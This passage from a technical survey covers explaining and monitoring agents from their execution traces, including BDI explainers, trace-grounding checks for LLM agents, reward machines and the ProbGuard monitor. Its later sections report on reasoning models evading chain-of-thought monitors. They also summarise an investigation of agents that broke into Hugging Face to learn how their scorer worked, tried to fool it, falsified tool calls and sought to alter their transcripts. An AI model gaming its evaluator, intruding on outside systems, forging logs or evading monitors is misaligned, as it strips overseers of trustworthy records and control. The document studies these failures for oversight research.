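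*AgentSpeaX*, a paper by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues for the 2026 EMAS workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, attaches a time to every goal, belief and preference. Its explainer works from plan instances, which record the plans the agent adopted, the actual values used in them and the time of adoption. When asked why a robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer returns factors from two times. At time 1 the robot believed there was no garbage, so it moved on and kept checking. At time 2 it believed there was garbage, so the plan for an empty square no longer applied and the robot adopted the goals that led to the pickup. Without the times, the explanation would contain both "garbage" and "no garbage".

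The explainer should be able to handle plan failure the same way. If one plan fails and the agent adopts another, the trace contains both adoptions, and the explainer can use the beliefs the agent held at the second. However, Winikoff and colleagues do not list failure among the features their cleaning-robot example tests.

AgentSpeaX also removes preconditions that earlier steps established. It writes the precondition as a list of alternatives, each a set of facts that must all be true, and deletes the facts that earlier steps established from each alternative. For example, if a delivery requires the robot to be carrying the box and a nurse to be present, the explanation only needs to mention the nurse, because the pickup established that the robot is carrying the box.

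The procedure as printed fails when earlier steps have fully satisfied one of a precondition's alternatives. Suppose an agent can get shop coffee if it has paid or has a voucher, and it has just paid. The procedure deletes "has paid", discards the empty alternative and returns "has a voucher". The explanation would then include a belief the agent may never have had. To fix this, the procedure should omit the whole precondition from the explanation if any alternative becomes empty, because the earlier steps have already satisfied it.

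Agents can ask each other for explanations using two new message types. An AskWhy message contains an action, its time and optionally a foil. The sender suspends the task that prompted the question until it receives a TellWhy message with the factors. A separate explainer computes the answer from beliefs, goals and actions that the agent reports as it runs, so the agent's interpreter does not need to change. If the action did not occur at that time, the answer is an empty set.

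The prototype has several limits:

- Winikoff and colleagues still translate Jason runs into Prolog by hand, because the program that would convert the logger's records does not exist yet.
- The explainer does not fully handle plans triggered by a change of belief, which agents need in order to react to what they perceive.
- It can trace a belief derived by a simple rule, but not one derived by a recursive rule or a rule with negation.
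- Jason programs rarely state the preconditions and effects of actions. Where they are missing, the explainer leaves them out.

### Ex-Plan: finding the event that ruled out the alternative

"Ann is not in her office" is a condition. A user may also want to know what happened to make it so. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, return events from the trace instead of a set of factors. Their main example is a household robot that orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers "why order rather than get?" in four steps:

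1. It finds the plan that produced the order. This plan applies if the robot is at the fridge and no beer is available.
2. It finds a plan that contains the foil, "get beer". If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions most resemble those of the real plan.
3. It lists the conditions that only the foil's plan requires. One is that beer is available.
4. It searches backwards from the choice of the real plan for the last event that made each of these conditions false.

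The search finds the moment when the robot, at the fridge, dropped its belief that beer was available. Ex-Plan returns that event, the choice of plan that followed, and the beer order.

Step 3 can include conditions that were not obstacles. The plan for getting beer, unlike the plan for ordering it, also requires that the robot is not already holding one. Davies and Esfandiari list only the availability of beer, although their formula would return both conditions. The extra condition does not affect the explanation here, because the robot was not holding a beer, so step 4 finds no event that made the condition false.

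Davies and Esfandiari's own comparison suggests that the goal-plan-tree method would give only a single belief as its answer, that no beer was available. Ex-Plan identifies the same obstacle and adds when it arose, but it returns nothing if the obstacle was there from the start. For example, if Ann had never been in her office, no event would have made her absent. Ex-Plan also can't explain a choice between two applicable plans, such as using the agent's own card or a colleague's, unless the trace records how the agent chose.

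In another test, a car turns left instead of right after a traffic warning. Ex-Plan identifies the event as the removal of the belief that the route goes right. A passenger would learn little from that without knowing that traffic caused the removal. Ex-Plan can follow causal links further back if the trace contains them. Davies and Esfandiari tested three scripted scenarios and did not ask users to judge the answers.

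### One refusal explained to three audiences

Even a correct explanation may be useless to someone who can't read it. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, build separate accounts of a run for users, designers and developers. They also use a beer robot, which in this case refuses a request because its owner has reached a daily limit:

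| Level | Audience | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Users | The robot checked the request and could not satisfy it, given the daily limit |
| Design | Designers | The goal of bringing beer failed, so the robot adopted its plan for too much beer and informed the owner |
| Implementation | Developers | Twelve log entries, including the reasoning cycle, the plan options, the internal actions and the message |

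Each higher-level event must be based on at least one event at the level below, and an explanation links only events at the same level. Explanations at different levels must also agree, so if one design event explains another, the log events behind the first must be part of the explanation of the log events behind the second. This prevents a simple explanation for users from containing a cause that the developers' explanation lacks.

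In the last entry of the developers' account of the refusal, the robot removes the goal of bringing beer "because the goal is achieved", although the owner received no beer. Jason closes a goal this way after a recovery plan succeeds, so the entry is accurate about the interpreter, but anyone but a developer would think the robot had delivered the beer.

Yan and colleagues' prototype covers the implementation and design levels. The domain level, which is for ordinary users, does not exist yet because it requires someone to supply knowledge about the application. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues took a more modest approach in an earlier prototype, described in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*. It uses a dictionary for each application to replace logical terms with ordinary phrases. This makes the wording easier to read, but a person still has to decide which events matter to a user.

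### How much shorter contrastive answers are

Winikoff measured the length of explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and up to five children per goal. These dimensions were based on a published tree for a real example. For each action in a tree, the software generated a trace containing that action, then compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for every valid foil.

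The median length of contrastive explanations stopped growing once full explanations had more than about ten factors, and it stayed roughly constant as full explanations grew to around 25. Two example trees from a competition for BDI agents also showed large reductions in the number of factors. These results apply to questions that name a foil. They are based only on the number of factors, so they do not show whether the remaining factors were the ones a person needed.

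### Whether people found the explanations helpful

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failing at least one attention check and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, with about 35 people in each group. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Software generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and a person put them into English.

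After each scenario, participants rated their trust and said whether the system had done what it should. Those who received explanations also rated the quality and level of detail of the explanations, and how well they understood the system. A longer set of questions measured trust in each system on a five-point scale. At the end, all participants read both kinds of explanation for every scenario and chose between them.

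| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in scenarios 1 and 2, full in 3 and 4, no significant preference in 5 and 6 | One-sample Wilcoxon |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Mann-Whitney |
| Trust | Higher for the pancake robot (median 3.5 against 3.0, p = 0.009) and the drone (3.67 against 3.17, p = 0.042) | Mann-Whitney |
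| Self-assessed understanding | Higher in scenario 2 only (p = 0.041) | Mann-Whitney |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in scenarios 1 (p = 0.005) and 2 (p = 0.040) | Mann-Whitney |

Several of these results are fragile because each additional test adds a chance of a false positive. For understanding and correctness, a simple correction for the six scenarios would require p below about 0.008, and only the result for correctness in scenario 1 would pass. For trust, the same correction for two systems would set the threshold at 0.025, which the pancake robot's result meets and the drone's does not.

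The mixed preferences may come from poorly chosen foils. In scenario 3, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. Both methods require the pancake to be ready, so the explanation left that out. But a participant who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all would have needed to know it. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

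### When a full explanation was worse than none

The comparison with the group that received no explanation used a Kruskal-Wallis test, followed by pairwise tests corrected for comparing three groups. In scenarios 3 and 4, people given full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people given none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). The results for contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from those for no explanation.

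Median trust was lower with a full explanation than with none, but the difference was not significant, although Winikoff's discussion also describes full explanations as reducing trust. The evidence of harm is therefore limited to the belief in correctness in two of the six scenarios (3 and 4), and neither result would remain significant after correcting for the number of scenarios. In these same two scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation when they could compare both. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations lower confidence, but the study did not vary length separately from content.

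If the effect is real, people's confidence in an explanation doesn't depend only on its faithfulness, meaning whether its factors are the ones that led to the action. Software derived the full and contrastive explanations from the same tree by related rules, so the full ones were no less faithful, yet people had less confidence in them. A plausible but invented explanation might also have earned high ratings. User ratings therefore can't establish faithfulness, which requires checking each factor against the trace and the agent's actual method of choosing.

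Higher trust is also desirable only when the agent deserves it. The study treats both systems as trustworthy, so it doesn't show which explanation would help people notice a mistake. Contrastive explanations in particular can hide a mistake, because they leave out whatever the action and the foil have in common. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly believes that its box is for ward 3, and a nurse asks why it is using door 7 rather than door 8, which leads to the same ward. The mistaken belief supports both routes, so the contrastive answer would omit it. The full explanation would include it, which is a reason to keep all the factors available even if the robot's first answer is short.

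## Explaining agents whose choices come from a learned model

The log of the delivery robot's entry through door 9 can show the position and goal that the learned navigator received and the move it returned, but there is no plan to explain the move. Similarly, the log of an agent driven by a language model contains prompts, answers and tool calls, but no plan library that connects them to reasons. Researchers have tried to explain these agents' choices using the model's own scores, evidence from the rest of the log, and the reasoning that the model writes down.

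### Logging the score of every option

Ancona and colleagues propose logging the numbers that the learner compares. In their office prototype, a neural network gives each possible move a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it makes that move and then continues as well as it can. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, each step carries a small penalty, and running out of time carries a larger one. The learning program returns the chosen move together with the Q-values of all valid alternatives. They say an explainer could then report that the agent chose one move over another because the chosen move had a higher Q-value.

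Suppose the delivery robot's navigator worked this way and gave door 9 a value of 7 and the corridor to door 8 a value of 5. "Door 9 scored higher" would be true, but it only restates the rule behind every choice the navigator makes and doesn't explain why door 9 scored 7. The door may be a real shortcut, or it may have been unlocked only in the training simulator. The navigator may also have tried the door so rarely that 7 is a poor estimate. The log would contain the same two numbers in all three cases.

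Other parts of the design narrow the possible explanations for a choice. The rewards are defined in the agent's symbolic part, where an engineer can read them. If they include no penalty for entering without a grant, nothing in training discouraged the robot from breaking P1. The prototype's network receives only the current area and the goal, so "it noticed a bed in the corridor" would be a false explanation of any of its choices. The robot does not choose moves between non-adjacent areas because a symbolic rule sets their values to minus infinity before the network's choice.

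The log also has to mark the random moves the agent makes during training, since such a move may happen to have the highest value. The design allows for this marking.

### Comparing what an agent assumed with what its log supports

Language models don't normally produce a value for each possible action. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, therefore work only from the log. Suppose a manager asks an agent how many boxes reached ward 3 in May and whether that was more than in April. The agent looks up May, finds 42 deliveries and answers "42, more than in April" without looking up April. The method processes this run in six steps:

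1. **Normalise the log.** Software converts the log into a sequence of actions and observations. It labels each observation as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection by the agent, error or final response, which keeps the agent's own text separate from what the tools returned.
2. **Split the goal into requirements.** Each must be small enough to check separately. Here they are the May count, the April count and the comparison.
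3. **Propose commitments and evidence.** At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by its next action, and which ones the log supports. Each proposal must point to an entry in the log.
4. **Check the pointers.** Ordinary code discards proposals that point to nothing or to the wrong type of entry. An optional check tests whether the cited text really establishes the requirement.
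5. **Assign labels.** Fixed rules compare the agent's commitment with the evidence.
6. **Write the explanation.** A language model turns the resulting report into prose and may refer only to what the report contains.

Step 5 has eight possible results for each requirement:

| Does the agent treat it as settled? | Support in the agent's own text? | Support in tool outputs? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
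| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |

In the example, the May count is externally grounded and the April count is ungrounded. The manager learns that the agent had no recorded basis for comparing the two counts, but not why the model did not look up the April count.

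The labels don't establish whether an answer is correct, since the label for May would be the same if the database had the wrong figure. "Self grounded" needs particular caution because if the agent had written "April was 30" in its notes, the April count would change from ungrounded to self grounded, which Vineis and colleagues class as behaviour that matches the evidence. For P1, only support from outside the agent should count.

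The method can also misidentify commitments, because it infers them from the next action. If a careful agent looked up the May figure twice, the method could label the first lookup "missed external evidence".

### How accurate the reports were

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 recorded runs of agents that answer questions with the help of tools such as web search. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the log and had it fill in the whole report at once. A person built reference reports directly from the logs for 32 of the runs, based on 12 questions. An entry counted as correct only if every detail matched the reference, including the cited evidence.

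The method's reports scored an average of 0.816 out of 1 on this measure, compared with 0.061 for the baseline's. Filling in such a detailed form in one attempt is hard, and a nearly correct entry earned nothing, so the baseline's score doesn't mean that the model misunderstood 94% of each run. The method's score fell to 0.644 on eight runs whose logs consisted mainly of the agent's reasoning and showed no explicit calls to outside tools.

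People also compared the final explanations with ones that the language model wrote directly from the log. They rated the method's explanation as more faithful to the log in 20 of 26 runs and equally faithful in the other six. They rejected 46% of the direct explanations as unfaithful. Many of the rejected explanations still seemed reasonably complete, so a reader without the log could easily have accepted them.

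A language model acting as judge was more lenient than people. It approved of the overall quality of 83% of the direct explanations that both rated, while people approved of 22%. The judge did better on faithfulness when it could compare explanations with the method's structured report. It then rejected 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful, but the published percentages imply that it also rejected about 20 that people had accepted. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a better decision about an agent.

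### Feature attribution and trace rubrics

Feature attribution is an older way to explain learned models. Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each part of an input contributed to one output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) starts by applying them to models that sort job advertisements into IT jobs and others. When the researchers altered the input, the rankings of influential words before and after had a correlation of 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 would mean an identical order. These figures measure how stable the explanations are, not whether they are correct.

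Chaduvula and colleagues studied agent logs from 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and 33 web-research tasks in AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each log without seeing the result and marked which of six rubrics the agent had violated, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping consistent track of the task's state. In the airline tasks, it found state-tracking errors in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one.

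These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although Chaduvula and colleagues report 22 failures and 28 successes elsewhere. Fisher's exact test on the implied counts gives about a 3% chance of a difference at least this large if state-tracking errors were unrelated to failure. This is weak evidence because the study examined six rubrics. AssistantBench has too few successful runs, only two, to confirm the pattern.

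A violation in the log may also be harmless. GPT-5 flagged faulty tool calls more often in successful airline runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), so an engineer can't assume that the first flagged error caused a failure.

To compare the two approaches, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six rubric marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP identified the rubrics that most influenced the predictions, led by whether the agent's actions matched the user's intent. It could not locate the step at which a run went wrong, but no method could have done so from these marks, because they do not record individual steps. SHAP also explained the simple model's predictions, not the agent's choices.

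The rubrics are more useful for debugging because each mark refers to a log that an engineer can inspect. However, Chaduvula and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-5's marks with human judgements. Vineis and colleagues cite earlier research that found leading language models unreliable at diagnosing failures from logs.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove an action

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. This text is a self-report, so it may not be a reliable substitute for the missing plan library. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed and flagging any mismatch. This would catch an agent that writes "I will check for a grant first" and then opens the door without checking, but not one that opens the door as announced and gives a false reason. To test a stated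 reason, an engineer could remove the circumstance it cites from the agent's input and rerun the choice. If the agent wrote that it chose door 9 because the corridor was blocked, it should choose differently when the input shows a clear corridor.

Gizmodo reported that a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents. A test in March 2026 was more reassuring. Bishop (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that OpenAI told 13 models to control their written reasoning in simple ways, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and they mostly failed. A model that can't do this would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning on purpose, but it could still unintentionally leave out the real cause of an action.

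By September 2026, that reassurance had weakened. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this kind of control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also measures monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the written reasoning. Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

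OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though it said the evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to do so. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but that doesn't make the written reasoning a better guide to why Astra acted.

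The cause of the decline is less clear. Forkast connects it to Astra's architecture, which runs the same network layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed did not necessarily blame the architecture for making Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. They worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

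The trace should still include the model's written reasoning, but an explainer should present it as the model's account. Wang and colleagues' framework has an attribute for how each record was produced, which could mark this text as self-reported. The log should also identify the model, since written reasoning deserves less weight when it comes from a model whose reasoning is known to be harder to monitor.

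### Inferring motives from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to establish why. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on the investigation at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't rerun its decisions under different conditions.

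An automated scorer was supposed to grade the agents, and some of their tasks were impossible. The investigators were more certain about some motives than others:

| Question | Answer from the records | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents want from Hugging Face? | Mainly clues about how the scorer worked, more than answers to their tasks | METR writes that this "seemed" to be the main motive |
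| Why did agents join in, although they recognised that it was outside their task? | They expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers | Training to collaborate may have contributed, but METR did not investigate this |
| How many were interested in altering their own transcripts? | At least 20% | Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50% |
| Why did they seem to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning? | Unknown | METR offers several guesses |

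The answer to the first question rests on more than the agents' written reasoning. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. Their messages and division of work also focused on fooling the scorer. The agents showed little interest in manipulating their written reasoning, which makes it somewhat more credible here, but it may still be incomplete.

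The investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board, based on a search of the transcripts for the actions that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. An explainer that relied on one of these entries would give a reason for an action that never happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

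Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR therefore has less confidence in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

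## Learning policies, rules and specifications from traces

The trace that explains why the delivery robot went through door 9 can also help change what the robot does next time. Engineers can use recorded runs to learn a policy, which picks the next action as the robot's navigator does. They can also learn rules or plans that a programmer would otherwise write by hand, or a model or specification that describes behaviour and can drive a monitor.

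### Policies from recorded moves

A reinforcement learner cuts each run into records of four parts: a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Q-learning, a common method, uses each record to move its estimate of the action's value towards

reward + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in the next state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula does not depend on what the agent did next, so the learner can reuse records from older versions of the policy. Deep Q-networks keep such records in a "replay buffer" and train on random samples from it. Consecutive steps of one run resemble each other, and random sampling breaks up this similarity, which makes training more stable.

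An agent can learn by imitating an expert, without being given rewards. One method copies the action the expert took in each state, and another infers rewards that would explain the expert's choices. A navigator that copied the hospital's porters would also pick up their bad habits.

### Reward machines

A reward usually depends on a single step. A robot sent to deliver a box to ward 3 would therefore earn the same reward for arriving with or without the box, unless its state recorded the box. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. The machine can change state when the robot picks up the box, so the reward for arriving can depend on the earlier pickup. It has a set of states, a starting state, terminal states, a rule for changing state and a rule for assigning rewards. A separate labelling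 function turns each raw step into the events that the machine reads, so an error in that function can produce the wrong reward.

This machine pays the robot for a delivery:

| State of the machine | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | pickup | Loaded | 0 |
| Loaded | deliver | Finished | 1 |
| Empty or loaded | entry without a grant | Finished | 0 |

All other events leave the state unchanged and give no reward. The last row ends the run at event 5 with no reward. Without it, the robot's trace would earn a reward of 1 at event 6, and training would reinforce the use of door 9. The monitor for P1 can supply the event "entry without a grant". In Toro Icarte and colleagues' own example, an agent likewise earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office, but the episode ends without a reward if it breaks a decoration on the way.

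The learner needs the machine's state as well as the robot's position, because the best move in a corridor depends on whether the robot already has the box. With both, the task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger set of states. The learner can also use the machine's structure to learn about both stages from one trip. After the robot drives down a corridor without the box, the learner can compute the reward the same move would have received with the box. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that methods of this kind need less experience and produce better policies.

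A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot reward a robot for returning as many trolleys as it borrowed when there is no limit on how many it can borrow. To avoid this restriction, Donnelly and colleagues build rewards from RML specifications.

### Symbolic rules around a Q-network

In NOVAE's office prototype, a BDI agent handles the rules and an external program does the learning. Each training step runs as follows:

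1. The agent encodes its current area and its goal as numbers, and looks up the adjacent areas in its beliefs.
2. It computes the reward for its last move: 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for running out of time and −1 otherwise.
3. It sends all this to the learning program, which stores the record and trains its Q-network on a random sample of earlier ones.
4. The program picks an adjacent area, sometimes at random and otherwise by the highest value. Random choices become rarer as training goes on.
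5. The agent moves there in the simulated office and perceives where it has arrived.

Restricting the choice to valid moves is called action masking. The prototype applies the mask to both random and chosen moves. It also applies the mask when it looks up the highest estimate for the next state, because otherwise the network could overrate an area based on a move that is impossible there.

Ancona and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs as a safety shield, but the mask only removes moves between areas that are not adjacent. Door 9 joins two adjacent areas, so the mask would still allow the move that broke P1. Engineers could also mask a door until its grant arrives, which would enforce P1 whatever the network had learned. Unlike a shield computed in advance, this mask would cover only the next move.

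The robot would not learn P1 from the rewards either. They depend on its location and the time taken, not on earlier events, so apart from the step count this "reward machine" needs only one state. Suppose the route through door 9 takes four moves and the permitted route takes seven. Ignoring the discount γ, the robot gets 100 − 3 = 97 for the first and 100 − 6 = 94 for the second. With a penalty of 2 for breaking P1, the door 9 route would still be better, at 95. A penalty above 3 would steer the robot away from door 9, but the network's input doesn't include grants, so the robot could not learn to use the door only when it has a grant.

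Ancona and colleagues report no learning results, such as a success rate, the number of training runs or a comparison with an unmasked learner. A comparison with shortest-path search would also be useful. The agent already knows which areas are adjacent and all moves count equally, so the search would find the best route without training. The printed algorithm also mistakenly applies the timeout penalty at step T, but its loop ends at step T − 1, so the penalty would never take effect.

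### New plans by random variation

NOVAE's second proposal is to learn readable plans instead of a network. Software would randomly change an agent's beliefs, plans or initial goal, run the agent many times and label each trace as a success or a failure. A learning program would then extract the plans that led to success and the conditions under which they work.

In the example, an agent has one plan for drinking coffee: go to the kitchen, find a cup, pour the coffee and drink. Random variation produces a second plan, which omits the first step and applies only if the agent is already in the kitchen. Its traces reach the same final state with one fewer action, so the learner keeps it.

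This is only a proposal, and most random plans would fail. The four actions in the example allow 340 sequences of one to four steps. Combined with four possible conditions (kitchen, office, garden or none), they make 1,360 plans. With 20 actions, there would be more than 670,000. The learner also tests only whether a plan succeeds, so it would keep a plan that reached the ward sooner by taking the robot through door 9 without a grant.

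Ancona and colleagues suggest two existing techniques for the learning step. One is inductive logic programming, which uses background facts and labelled examples to search for logical rules that cover the successes but not the failures. Given runs that began in different rooms, it could infer that the short coffee plan works only in the kitchen. It would need some failed runs from other rooms, because the rule "the short plan always works" would fit equally well if every run began in the kitchen.

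Process mining needs no labels. It takes an event log of many cases, each an ordered sequence of events, and maps which activities follow which. For conversational agents, *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats each session as a case, and must first group differently worded replies into activities such as asking for confirmation. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) mapped 371 cases from a coffee shop run by agents and found, for example, that the order agent handed work to the inventory agent 191 times. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) adds causal discovery, which looks for dependencies between tool calls, to find where an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

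Such maps show which routes agents commonly take, but they cannot produce a plan that no agent has tried. Ancona and colleagues value both techniques for their transparency but think both may work poorly on very large numbers of traces.

### A formula from good and bad traces

Software can also infer a specification from examples. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods for learning LTL formulas. The standard task is to find the smallest formula that every trace in a positive set satisfies and every trace in a negative set violates. A formula's size is its number of distinct parts, so G ¬enter9 has size three: enter9, ¬enter9 and the whole formula.

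One method uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of constraints. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the method writes constraints that describe a well-formed formula with n parts and require it to classify every example correctly. The first n for which the solver finds a solution gives the smallest such formula. Without the limit on size, the task would be trivial, because a formula could list the differences between the positive and negative traces, but that formula would not help classify new ones. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves that no efficient method can solve the size-limited task in every case, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

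Suppose the only negative example is the robot's trace and the only positive one is the same trace without event 5. The smallest formula that separates them is G ¬enter9, "never go through door 9", which also forbids entries with a grant. An engineer could add a positive trace in which the robot receives a grant for door 9 and goes straight through. Now G(enter9 → O grant9) fits all three traces, but so does G(enter9 → Y grant9), which requires the grant at the immediately preceding step. Both formulas have five parts, so size gives no reason to prefer either. A labeled trace with another event between the grant and the entry would distinguish them.

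Trace labels can also be wrong, so some methods let the learned formula misclassify a few traces and minimise their share. The formula could then misclassify a rare but legitimate route.

### When every example is good

Negative traces are often scarce because producing them can cause harm, as when a car hits a pedestrian. With only positive traces, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which allows everything, including the entry through door 9. The strictest consistent formula allows only the recorded traces, so the robot would violate it by visiting a new ward.

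Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, look for a description between these extremes. An engineer sets a maximum size, and the software finds an automaton within that size that accepts all the examples and is as strict as possible. One automaton is stricter than another if it accepts a proper subset of what the other accepts. The software starts with the automaton that accepts everything, then repeatedly uses a SAT solver to find a stricter one that still accepts the examples, until none exists within the size limit.

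The learned automaton depends heavily on the chosen number of states. If the robot's lawful six-event trace is the only example, a one-state automaton has to accept everything, while an eight-state automaton can accept that trace and nothing else. Roy and colleagues also note Gold's 1967 proof that positive examples alone, however many, cannot in general identify the exact automaton.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use a much faster method to build automata for language-model agents. Their program arranges all observed sequences in a tree and then merges all points reached by the same kind of event. An agent with 20 kinds of event therefore gets 21 states, one for each kind and one for the start. On twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

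The automata help predict failures. In the best case, a predictor using them ranked a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. One automaton built from the runs of four language models on τ²-bench could replay each model's runs, which suggests that the tools and tasks shaped the order of actions more than the choice of model.

### ProbGuard: warning before a violation

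A model learned from traces can also estimate what will happen next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns when a violation becomes likely. Experts define the unsafe states and a few true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is one state of the model. The software counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

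A move that never occurred in the recordings may still be possible, so the software adds one to the count of each possible successor state. If it has observed 20 moves from a state with four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24 instead of zero. Moves that experts rule out as impossible stay at zero.

Suppose the delivery robot's trip down the corridor ends in a delivery 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot stops at door 9 without a grant. From there it goes through 20% of the time and turns back to the corridor 80% of the time. Let c and d be the chances of an eventual violation from the corridor and from the door. Then c = 0.1d and d = 0.2 + 0.8c, so c ≈ 0.02 and d ≈ 0.22. The chance of staying safe is about 98% in the corridor and 78% at the door. A monitor with a 90% threshold would warn as soon as the robot stopped at door 9, whereas the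 monitor for P1 reports nothing until the robot has gone through.

The researchers tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms:

| Warn if the chance of staying safe falls below | Warning time, median (range) | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2 s (0.01–15.8 s) | 0% |
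| 0.5 | 9.3 s (0.01–23.0 s) | 75% |
| 0.7 | 15.8 s (0.8–38.7 s) | 100% |

The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before the violation, but at a threshold that also flagged every safe drive, so it is not evidence of useful prediction. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

In a second test, a household agent running GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks with possible hazards. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider.

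| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning it instead preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks and prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs, although the agent could ignore the warning.

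Each Markov chain was built from only 30 traces. The researchers calculated that estimates within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would require 185 to 1,016 traces for the car and 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent. More traces would not correct for a poor choice of statements. If the robot is more likely to force door 9 after two refused requests, but no statement records refusals, the chain will average over cases with and without those refusals and underestimate the risk after them.

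*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to give warnings without expert definitions. The network learns from finished runs and their final verdicts which beginnings tend to end in failure. With alarm thresholds set to flag about 10% of successful runs, it caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. In one failed run of 20 steps, the first alert came at step 13. The network predicts failure as the benchmark defines it, which may not include breaking a rule.

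### A mined specification approves the agent's habits

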